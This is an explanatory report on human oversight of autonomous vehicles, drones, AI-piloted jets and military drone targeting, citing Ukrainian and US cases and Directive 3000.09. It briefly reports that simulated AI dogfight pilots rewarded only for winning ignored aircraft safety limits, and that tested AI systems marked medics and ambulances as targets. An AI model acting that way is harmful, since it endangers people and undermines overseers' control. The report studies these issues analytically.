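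Europe regulates supervised systems more directly. UN Regulation 171 limits which manoeuvres a car may start by itself, requires prompts for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and restricts manoeuvres when the driver seems inattentive. Tesla has asked for exemptions from all three rules, provided the car can monitor the driver visually. It says its trained network is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". That may be a good reason to reconsider limits on how sharply the car may turn, but it is a poor reason to let the car change lanes while the driver is looking away, since the safety case for a supervised system depends on the driver watching.

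In trial guidelines issued in December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport allowed fully automated taxis to operate without a safety officer on board if the city government agreed, but required at least one remote officer for every three vehicles.

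## How drones navigate and choose a flight path

Drone operators make many navigation decisions before take-off, because the autopilot has to apply them by itself if the radio link fails. A self-driving taxi that loses contact with its remote assistants can usually stop at the roadside and wait, but a drone has to stay in the air while it waits and may have only a few minutes of battery left.

### From mission plan to motors

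Suppose a mountain rescue team uses a small multicopter to look for a missing walker. The operator draws the search area on a map and sets a height and speed. These choices form the mission plan, which may stay the same for the whole flight. Path-planning software turns the plan into parallel lines, close enough together for the camera to cover the ground between them, with a detour round a radio mast. Position control then keeps the drone on each line, while stabilization, the fastest layer, adjusts tilt and thrust.

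The layers depend on one another because an ordinary multicopter cannot push itself sideways. A common quadcopter can independently control only its position in three dimensions and one rotation (Báča, 2024, *Lecture 2*). It must tilt to move sideways, so position control works only if stabilization does.

A fixed-wing drone stalls if it flies too slowly, and it loses speed if it climbs by raising its nose without adding throttle. PX4 therefore controls height and airspeed together, using a target for each to calculate a throttle setting and a pitch angle. Roughly speaking, the throttle changes the aircraft's total energy and the pitch trades speed for height.

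A drone plans its path with the same search and optimization methods as a car, but in three dimensions. Adding 100 levels of height to a grid of 100 by 100 cells increases the number of cells from 10,000 to a million. The problem is still often easier than driving, because the sky is mostly empty and a drone can climb over many obstacles. A drone also has fewer traffic rules to follow, mainly height limits, restricted areas and the duty to keep clear of other aircraft. But it has no lane to narrow down its options, and its cost function must account for wind and battery charge.

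A drone also has to use battery power to lift the computer that plans its path. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that weighs 966 grams with everything on board. To keep up with 90 images a second, its software keeps only 29 per cent of each one's pixels, where possible by cropping the image to the region where the next gates should appear. This saves a lot of computing, but if the drone's estimate of its position is wrong, it may look for the gates in the wrong part of the image.

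### Finding a position without satellites

Satellite navigation usually gives a drone's position to within a few metres, and the error does not grow during the flight. But hills, buildings and deliberate interference can block the signals. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own sensors.

Inertial sensors work anywhere, but a constant error in them causes a position error that grows with the square of the time. In the earlier example, the position error was 18 metres after one minute and would be 1,800 metres after ten.

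A camera can slow the growth of errors in the drone's estimated position. Software follows features such as field corners from one image to the next and works out how the drone has moved. A single camera cannot distinguish a short movement close to the ground from a longer one higher up, so the software also needs the drone's height or its inertial readings. Errors then grow roughly with the distance flown. If they are 1 per cent of that distance, the estimated position of a drone flying at 10 metres per second will be off by about 60 metres after ten minutes.

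Neither method can remove an error that has already built up. Correcting it requires a reference with a known position, and one option is to match the camera's view to stored aerial images. A match gives a position on the map, which the software can combine with its existing estimate using a Kalman filter. Matching works poorly over water, fresh snow or uniform forest. A false match can be worse than none because it may shift the estimated position to the wrong valley. The software can reject matches far from the drone's estimated position, but that estimate becomes less certain after a long gap between matches.

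Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone had no satellite signals or external tracking in the race hall, so it estimated its position by comparing camera images with a map of the gates. Violent turns pushed its accelerometer past its limit, and the position estimate quickly went wrong. Two of four flights with the original software crashed. The team then changed the software to use accelerations predicted by a model of the drone whenever the sensor reached its limit, and the next three flights succeeded. Three flights are very few, but the new software also tracked the drone correctly when the team replayed the data from the crashes.

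Electrical interference also corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone could finish the course with half its images corrupted. In the worst case, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

### Racing against human champions

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, beat champion human pilots in races in 2022, and *Nature* published the work in 2023. It used a two-lens camera, inertial sensors and a network that detected gates. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then set the drone's total thrust and rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives. Swift won several races and set the fastest time, reaching about 22 metres per second. But its developers controlled the indoor track and had used an external motion-tracking system there to train part of its software.

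The Abu Dhabi race of April 2025 removed that advantage. The organizers supplied the drones, each with one camera, and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The track had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and each race lasted two laps. Bahnam and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, entered a drone whose control network has three layers of 64 neurons. The network replaces both position control and stabilization by sending commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. Perception remains separate, and *SkyDreamer* (2025) points out that all champion-level racing systems so far have been modular.

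The Delft drone won the time trial and then knocked out three human world champions. DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls it the first win by an AI-controlled drone over a human pilot in an international racing competition. The drone finished its first two knockout races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while human pilots' times in other races included 19.14 and 20.74 seconds. None of its three opponents has a recorded time against it, and the drone has no recorded time in the final either. It presumably won the final by getting further than its opponent, so that win is weaker evidence of its speed than the recorded times.

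People still chose how much risk the drone took. The Delft team trained several networks, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. Its most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial completed five of seven. The team used an even faster network for the semi-final and final. That makes sense in a knockout race, where a crash means missing the next round, but a rescue team would probably choose the slower, more reliable network.

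A human pilot won the next championship, in January 2026. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that TII Racing flew the fastest autonomous lap, in 12.032 seconds. In the human-versus-AI final, TII's drone and the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won four races each before the drone clipped a gate in the ninth. According to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, a TII researcher said that Kim, unlike the drone, could recover after a crash. She added that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could disrupt the drone's sensors. Kim's 5–4 win is too narrow to show which side was better, but it suggests that reliability had become the drone's main weakness.

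Both championships took place on a track that the teams knew. The AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest set up by the defence company Anduril, gave teams identical drones and did not tell them exactly where the gates would be. About 3,000 teams entered. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a Czech team whose drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next. One team member compared this to a robot vacuum cleaner. The method was slow, but it got the team into the ten-team final. By the same account, a rival team's drone took off at full speed and crashed into the first gate.

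### An AI pilot with people in the cockpit

The US Air Force has tested AI control in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 fighter. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the programme began in simulation, where AI pilots beat human pilots in all five fights. The AI pilots had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Their objective rewarded winning, so the developers had to add the limits needed for real flight.

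The X-62A then made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. In the last two weeks, it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, first practising defensive manoeuvres and then nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

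Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could switch the AI off, but they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if all 21 flights counted and each had a one in eight chance of needing a pilot to step in, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that none did. Officials would not tell Defense News how often the AI won. They said the aim was to show that such tests could be safe, and the results on that narrower question are good.

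The safety pilots were also in a much better position than most supervisors, because they were professionals on a short, demanding test that left little room for the boredom that contributed to the Tempe crash. A safety pilot was also aboard when the Air Force Secretary flew in the X-62A in May 2024, and FlightGlobal notes that the aircraft always carries one.

Testing has since moved towards longer distances and more ordinary aircraft. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI software on the X-62A used infrared sensor data to intercept other aircraft 27 times in eight flights. In July, DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. The pilot stays on board and can change between human and AI control with a switch. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle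 Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights within visual range as routine for AI and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

### Drones that fly with fighters

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside piloted fighters. Two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, are in testing. Nobody is on board to switch off the software, so people supervise it from the ground or from another aircraft.

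The crew directs the drone through a mission plan. *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes a spring 2026 exercise in which airmen from an operational unit ran the YFQ-44A themselves. Defence Leaders' *U.S. Air Force Puts Anduril's YFQ-44A Combat Drone Through Its Paces* reports that they used a laptop to upload mission plans, start the aircraft's automatic taxi and take-off, and give it new tasks in flight. An Anduril executive quoted by Air Force Times said that no operator was flying the aircraft with a stick and throttle "behind the scenes". The software therefore controls the aircraft between instructions, including steering on the runway and holding a course.

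A fighter pilot can give similar instructions. In a February 2026 test, an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone standing in for the new ones. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists the commands as tactical manoeuvres, changes to waypoints, patrol patterns and simulated engagements. In October, an F-22 pilot controlled a YFQ-44A from the cockpit for the first time, according to *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026). A pilot flying one aircraft has little attention to spare for steering another, so commands like "patrol here" are probably the only practical kind.

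The tests have since become more complex. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that several of the drones had flown in formation for the first time, using Shield AI's Hivemind software, and had practised air combat tactics beyond visual range. In early December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported a test launch of an air-to-air missile, and Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* said four of the aircraft were taking part in their largest evaluations so far.

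These reports mostly cover first-time achievements, so they show that the aircraft can do something, but not how often it goes wrong or how often a person has to correct it. The same aircraft can also run different software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reported that the YFQ-44A had flown with two different autonomy systems by February 2026, while the YFQ-42A had flown with software from Collins. Two identical aircraft running different software might follow different flight paths when a pilot gives them the same order, so a good test record with one system is only limited evidence about the other.

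### Sharing a search between drones

Suppose the rescue team now has three drones. Each flies at 10 metres per second and its camera covers a strip 50 metres wide, so it can search at most 0.9 square kilometres on a 30-minute battery. Together they can search at most 2.7 square kilometres. If the search area is four square kilometres, the team has to decide where to look first.

A common way to divide the work is an auction. The software splits the area into parts, each drone calculates what it would cost to search each part, and the software picks the cheapest combination. Sending each drone to whatever is nearest can be a poor substitute. Take two of the drones and the number of minutes each needs to reach a wood and a lake shore:

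| Drone | Wood | Lake shore |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 12 |

If drone A flies to the wood because the wood is closer, drone B has to fly to the lake, and the total is 16 minutes. Sending A to the lake and B to the wood reduces the total to 10 minutes.

The software should also consider where the walker is likely to be. Suppose the wood and the shore each have a 50 per cent chance, and a drone would spot someone under the trees only 60 per cent of the time. If a search of the wood finds nobody, the probability that the walker is there falls to

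$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5}\approx0.29$$

There is now a 71 per cent chance that the walker is at the shore, so the next free drone should go there. The accuracy of this figure depends on the first guess, which is where a person can help most. If the walker's family mentions that she always eats lunch by the lake, the operator can raise the shore's starting probability before any drone takes off.

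A computer on the ground can assign all the tasks, which is simple but requires a link to every drone. The drones can instead exchange bids for tasks among themselves, so they can continue if the ground link fails. Two groups that lose contact with each other may then both search the same place. A worse problem arises if a drone claims the shore and crashes on the way, because the others might leave that area unsearched. One solution is for a claim to expire unless the drone keeps renewing it.

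Drones also have to avoid one another. The Delft racing drone could not detect other drones and crashed into one in a four-drone race in 2025. In a similar race in January 2026, two drones clipped gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course. *On Your Own* (2025) lists coordination between several autonomous racers among the field's open problems. A rescue team can make coordination much easier by giving each drone its own area and height, but racing drones all have to pass through the same small gates.

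### What the operator decides, and what happens when the link fails

The operator's main navigation decisions differ in how well they survive the loss of the link:

| Decision | Usual timing | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Before take-off | The stored boundary still applies |
| Route | Before take-off, with changes in flight | The drone has only the last version it received |
| Limits on height, speed and battery use | Before take-off | The stored limits still apply |
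| Recall | In flight | The order cannot reach the drone |

Recalling the drone is the operator's last way to correct a bad plan, and the only one of these decisions that always needs a working communications link. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what the drone will do if it has no link.

The drone can *hold* its position, which suits a short loss of contact, such as when a hill comes between it and the operator. A multicopter can hover and a fixed-wing drone can circle, but both use energy. The drone can also *return* to its starting point if it has enough charge and can navigate there. A drone six kilometres from home that flies at 15 metres per second needs 6.7 minutes to get back in still air, and ten minutes against a wind of 5 metres per second. If it first holds for five minutes to try to regain contact, it needs 15 minutes of charge in that wind. A straight line home may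 also run into a radio mast that the planned route avoided.

It can *land* where it is, which may be best when the battery is low or the drone no longer knows its position. Landing is a bad choice over a lake or a busy road. Or it can *continue* the mission. This may suit the search for the walker if the operator expects gaps in coverage, because the drone can store its pictures and deliver them later. But if a rescue helicopter enters the valley, the operator cannot tell the drone to leave.

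The operator or manufacturer also has to decide how long the signal must be gone before the drone treats the link as lost. A drone that turns back after every two-second gap may never finish a search in the mountains. If it waits 30 seconds, it flies another 450 metres at 15 metres per second while nobody can redirect it.

Interference that blocks the link can also block satellite signals, so a drone may have to return home using a position estimate that is getting worse. With an error of 60 metres, as in the camera example, it could still find the right field, but not a landing pad.

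Armed forces choose from the same four responses, but the consequences differ. An opponent may capture a military drone that lands by itself, and a drone that continues its mission may follow orders its crew would have changed. Permission to keep flying without a link does not necessarily include permission to attack, which depends on who selects and approves the target.

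## How military drones find targets and who approves an attack

Suppose an army drone films a road with several hundred vehicles on it, and an hour later a second drone attacks one of them. In that hour, people and software have to search the video, detect possible targets, classify and track them, select one and approve the attack. Software can now do at least part of most of these steps. In most documented cases a person still chooses the target, though often from a short list that software produced, and sometimes well before the weapon arrives.

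### Seven steps from search to engagement

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the US think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It treats detection, classification and tracking as one technology, called automatic target recognition. The other steps involve more human judgement.

| Step | What software does | Where a person acts |
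|---|---|---|
| Search | Flies the route; ranks video feeds by visible activity | Chooses the area and the mission |
| Detection | Marks anything that might be a target | Watches the video and may spot what the software missed |
| Classification | Estimates what the object is, such as a truck or a person | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Tracking | Follows the object and forecasts its movement | Drops the track or switches to another object |
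| Selection | Sometimes ranks the candidates | Usually picks the one to attack |
| Approval | Usually waits for a person's answer | Authorizes or refuses the attack |
| Engagement | Often steers the last part of the flight | Can call off the attack only if the link works and the weapon allows it |

Selecting a target means choosing which object to attack, and someone may still have to approve the attack before it can go ahead. The pilot of a small attack drone may do both by pressing one button. In a headquarters, an analyst might select a building and a commander might refuse to approve the attack because there are flats next door.

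The steps can also take place on different machines. According to CSIS, a reconnaissance drone called Vector finds targets for Ukrainian forces and sends the targets' positions to heavier strike drones. The strike drone's crew may never see the video that led to the choice of target.

Accounts of how well the software detects targets differ widely. CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions. But the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognize targets at 500 metres. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian drone officer said that in battlefield tests the software regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.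 Radio Svoboda (2026), by contrast, quotes an account of software marking a target a kilometre away before the operator had noticed it. These accounts could all be true, because cameras, weather and targets vary.

A drone can also hit something other than the target a person approved. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage, published in January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris that nobody had selected.

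A Ukrainian system automates most of the work of intercepting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said it had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region (Ukrinform, *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions*). An operator watches the targets, selects one and authorizes the attack. The system then flies the interceptor to the Shahed, identifies it and homes in. The 95 per cent is the share of the work that the system does, and the operator's two decisions are part of the other 5 per cent. Mistakes are less dangerous than they would be on a road, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022.

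### Twenty military vehicles among a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 20 of them are military. A detector flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others. It finds 19 of the 20 military vehicles, but 3 per cent of the 980 civilian ones is about 29. The chance that a flagged vehicle is military is therefore

$$\frac{0.95\times20}{0.95\times20+0.03\times980}\approx0.39$$

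or 39 per cent. Most of the flags are wrong because there are so many more civilian vehicles to be wrong about.

Now suppose that a person reviews every flag, approves all 19 correct ones and removes some of the errors. If the drones then attack everything that remains, the averages are:

| Errors removed by the reviewer | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of attacks (%) |
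|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 29.4 | 61 |
| 20 per cent | 19 | 23.5 | 55 |
| 80 per cent | 19 | 5.9 | 24 |

In both of the last two rows, a person must approve every attack, so both have a human in the loop. But the weaker reviewer approves four times as many attacks on civilian vehicles as the better one. Even the better reviewer approves an attack on a civilian vehicle about a quarter of the time.

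Reducing the detector's false alarms would protect more civilians than finding a better reviewer. If the false-alarm rate fell from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent, the detector would flag about three civilian vehicles before anyone checked. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 99 per cent would find less than one extra military vehicle on average and would not protect any civilians.

It may be hard to find a reviewer who removes 80 per cent of the errors. The reviewer often works from the same image as the software, so both can mistake a farm lorry under a tarpaulin for a military one. People also tend to accept the software's suggestions, which would move the result towards the middle row.

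Public claims about accuracy rarely include the numbers needed for this calculation. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that its software identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. That is a score the software gives to a picture, and the share of flagged vehicles that are really Russian also depends on how many Russian vehicles were present. CSIS reports a false positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles. The network is very good if this means that 1.6 per cent of its alerts are wrong, but if it means that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set off an alert, false alerts could easily outnumber real ones.

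Recognizing an object is also a different task from judging whether anyone may attack it. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports on tests by Vals AI, a US company, in which leading AI systems marked civilians, medics and ambulances as targets. In one comparison, 14 systems received the same computer-generated picture with two prompts, one that described a realistic scene with wounded people and medics and one that described the picture as coming from a computer game. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers prefer small models trained for narrow tasks, so the results don't give an error rate for any drone in use. But they do suggest that software can label an ambulance correctly and still propose to attack it, a kind of mistake that the road example leaves out.

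### The last human decision in six weapons

Makers, users and opponents describe the same weapon differently, so labels such as "autonomous" are hard to apply. The last decision a person made before the weapon struck is often more informative. This table compares those decisions, mostly using Just Security's accounts.

| Weapon | Last human decision | Status of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | To launch it into an area to attack radars | Documented capability; the label "autonomous" is arguable |
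| Switchblade 600, earlier versions (US) | Which target to dive at | Just Security's account |
| Altius (US) | Whether to attack a target the drone has identified | Maker's claim |
| Kargu-2 in Libya (Turkey) | Which target to attack, or only whether to launch | Dispute between the maker and some analysts |
| V2U (Russia) | To launch it | Ukrainian intelligence claim |
| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Which target to lock on to | Ukrainian officials and developers |

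Weapons that pick their own targets are older than the current interest in AI. Harpy, for example, has been able to find and destroy radars since the early 1990s. Its task is much narrower than finding a military truck in traffic. Airports and ships use radars too, but far fewer civilian objects could be mistaken for an air-defence radar than for a military truck.

The dispute over the Kargu-2 drone began with a 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the war in Libya. Libyan government forces had used the drones against supply convoys and retreating fighters, apparently without a data connection between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. An operator could have selected a target before the link ended, so the lack of a connection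 doesn't prove that the drones acted fully autonomously.

Ukrainian intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could select and attack targets without an operator. In June of that year, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone, probably the same type, that flew in groups of two to six and reportedly did not need a person to authorize the final strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, but the same analysis concluded that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. Ukraine has examined captured Russian drones, so its claims have some physical basis, but it also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

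With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target, and the drone can then complete the attack without a link to the pilot. A drone that locks on from 300 metres and flies at 20 metres per second arrives 15 seconds later. From two kilometres, it takes 100 seconds. Better recognition software lets the pilot hand over control earlier, which helps against jamming, but it also leaves more time for a soldier to surrender or a civilian car to pull up alongside the target before the drone arrives. If the link is lost, the pilot cannot call off the attack in either case.

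### Ukrainian practice in 2025 and 2026

Ukrainian forces want automatic steering mainly because jamming cuts the link to so many of their drones. CSIS reports that automatic steering raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a crew would need an average of 6.7 attempts at a 15 per cent success rate and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

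The figures probably describe fairly good conditions. A manufacturer who had tested such drones for nearly two years called the technology "raw" in May 2025, the Institute for the Study of War reported. He said it worked poorly on the small drones along the front, particularly against moving targets. The technology was also still rare. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about one for every 200 drones it built that year.

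By autumn 2025, Ukrainian forces were using drones that could lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres automatically, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, said that a person should make the final decision where civilians or surrendering soldiers might be at risk. He also said that a system able to find and destroy targets entirely by itself did not exist yet, although Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices".

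Some developers have chosen not to let their weapons fire automatically, for practical reasons. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns whose software detects and tracks people. It told the BBC that it could enable automatic firing but had not, because the software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian in a similar uniform. As with the Altius, a setting may determine whether the weapon needs human approval to fire.

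Euromaidan Press reached a similar conclusion in spring 2026 after more than a dozen interviews. It reported that tracking, navigation and terminal guidance were common but fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. One of its sources, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard, disagreed, saying that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

Fedorov's statements that summer support the developer's account. In June, dev.ua's *Fedorov* quoted the minister as calling cheap drones that search for and destroy targets the "next step". At the end of July, after losing his post, he told the New York Times that Ukraine had already tested such a drone in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drone chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot and that Ukraine had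 not mass-produced it. Fedorov is a well-placed source because he championed the programme as minister, but he also said that he might join a company developing such a weapon.

His account is hard to reconcile with Ukraine's official position. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and engages targets without a person, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that prohibition would also rule out terminal guidance, so it presumably concerns the choice of target. Kyiv could argue that testing a weapon is not the same as fielding it, though the effect on whatever the drones hit in Crimea would have been the same.

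### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026, New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human approval about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, ten drones flew towards the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, cut their communications and used onboard AI to find and attack targets. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the claim.

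According to Kokhanovskyy's account in Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light*, a drone would enter a "terminator mode" after about ten minutes near the front and attack whatever it found, while its operators had no video and no way to intervene. He said the attack hit "a couple of" soldiers and one truck, and that a piloted drone checked the area afterwards.

That later flight is the only check anyone has described, and it could show bodies and a wrecked truck but not whether software had chosen the targets. On an active front, another weapon might have done the damage. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says a manufacturer "confirmed" the deaths, but this was the same claim from the industry that builds the drones, with no second witness. The story is plausible because software that detects people and vehicles is widely available, but it is still one developer's account of a secret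 test, and developers benefit from a reputation for advanced weapons.

If the account is true, the last human decision was the choice of area and time. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". As in the road example, we can measure false alarms: a drone that attacks every person it detects has a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent among detected civilians. Civilians would be safe only if the operators had picked an area with none in it, and nobody could correct a mistake about that once the drones had cut the link.

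Small Wars Journal says a confirmed test would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. Analysts who believe the Kargu-2 drone acted autonomously in Libya would put the first use several years earlier.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is better evidence for a more recent case. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians during an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose an exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Three days earlier, DSnews.ua (2026) had published a warning from Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", that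 Russia was using autonomous Molniya drones widely in the city.

There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), it flew in a group of about six drones that sent no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the small Nvidia computer in each. Nvidia identified the computers from the photos. The reporters did not publish photos of any wreckage from the drone that killed the three people.

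The evidence that the drone selected its own target is weaker. A drone that flies to one stored location without choosing a target could also have a camera, a computer and no antenna. The software would show which kind it was, and Ukrainian officials say they could read it because the computer was not encrypted. They say it contained images of the terrain and showed which types of object the drone had been trained to attack. No outside group has published its own examination of the software. Investigators may learn less from the next case, because some drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, which may not happen again, and anyone who wants to hide how a weapon works can encrypt its computer.

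Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. But the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, so the immediate cause was probably a navigation failure, and target selection may have played no part. The operators had already chosen to attack the station, so requiring a person to approve the exact tank would not have protected anyone from them.

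### Approving a group that scatters

Whether the Zaporizhzhia drone selected its own target depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, an operator selected it and the drone only picked the point of impact, but if it was one of the station's propane tanks, the drone selected it. Under the US definitions, the propane tanks at one named station could arguably be a "specific target group" selected by an operator. The drone, which news reports called fully autonomous, might then count as semi-autonomous.

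In Just Security's example from the opening section, an operator approves an attack on a formation of enemy tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. At 20 kilometres an hour, each tank could be up to 6.7 kilometres from where the reconnaissance aircraft saw it. The operator approved an attack on a few vehicles in one field, but the drones now have to search a circle the size of a city, about 140 square kilometres.

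The approval could mean those particular tanks, wherever they go. But software that can recognize a tank usually can't tell whether it is the same tank as before, especially if nothing tracked it in between. The approval could also mean any tank within the circle. That is easier for software to apply, but the drones could then attack a tank that was never in the formation, including a friendly tank or one whose crew is trying to surrender. The operator would in effect have approved a type of vehicle and an area, which is close to the instructions an autonomous weapon receives.

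According to Just Security, a geographical limit does not solve the problem. If the drones broke the law, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation was responsible.

A time limit on approval would help, because the area the tanks could have reached grows with the square of the delay. If approval lapsed after five minutes, that area would be only about nine square kilometres, but the drones would then need new approval or have to turn back. This would be a problem for a force whose links often fail. Tracking the formation throughout would be better still, since the drones could then attack the same vehicles that the operator saw.

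### What software has chosen before take-off

Software may select the video a person watches and the objects shown on their map before that person chooses a target. Maven, the best-known American example, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone footage. It now puts these detections on a map with other intelligence, where military staff can nominate targets and match them with weapons.

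Ukraine's equivalent is Delta, a shared map of the battlefield with several AI tools attached. Myronenko told the BBC that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, or nearly 1,700 a day. If each lasted half an hour, watching them all would take more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. So the software ranks the feeds, according to CSIS, putting fighting and large troop movements above mostly empty fields. Other tools transcribe intercepted Russian calls, pull out names and places, and add them to the map, and crews can then send drones to check. In 2025, people still did most of the classifying and logging of what the videos showed, but CSIS expected the tools to start proposing which targets to attack first and with which weapons.

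This sorting is necessary, and it probably finds many targets that tired analysts would miss. It also affects what the person who approves an attack can know. For example, video of families using a yard every afternoon may rank low because it shows no military activity, so a commander who later sees a truck there may never learn about the families.

How much a crew should trust a detector also depends on where the drone is sent. Suppose that intelligence software sends the drone from the road example to a different road, where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. The same detector would flag 475 military vehicles and 15 civilian ones, so 97 per cent of its flags would be correct instead of 39 per cent. Good targeting software can therefore protect civilians before any drone takes off. But if the software has misinterpreted an intercepted call and the second road has the same ordinary traffic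 as the first, most of the vehicles attacked by a crew that trusts the flags will be civilian.

US policy on autonomous weapons barely covers this stage because it classifies weapons, and a map with suggested targets is not a weapon. A missile that a person fires at a building can count as semi-autonomous even if software found the building, ranked it first and recommended the missile. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon address this gap in its update of the policy. It cites "agentic warfare", the US company Scale AI's term for AI systems that would plan and carry out several steps of an operation and present commanders with courses of action. It is unclear how the current categories would apply to such a system, even if a person approved every strike.

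## Rules on human judgement over the use of force

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the first version dates from November 2012. The directive allows weapons to select and attack targets by themselves if they meet certain standards and, in most cases, senior officials approve them. It does not ban autonomous weapons or promise to keep a human in the loop, though people often describe it in these ways.

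### What the directive requires

The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement before an attack by deciding where to send the weapon, what it may attack and for how long, even if nobody approves each strike. Just Security points out that the rule does not require constant control, and that "appropriate levels" has no formal or agreed definition.

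One of the more precise requirements is that a weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This would help in the case of the tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the commander intended an attack within five minutes and two kilometres, the drones would have to stop or get further input once they reached either limit. But if the commander set loose limits, the drones could keep searching for targets for a long time without breaking this rule.

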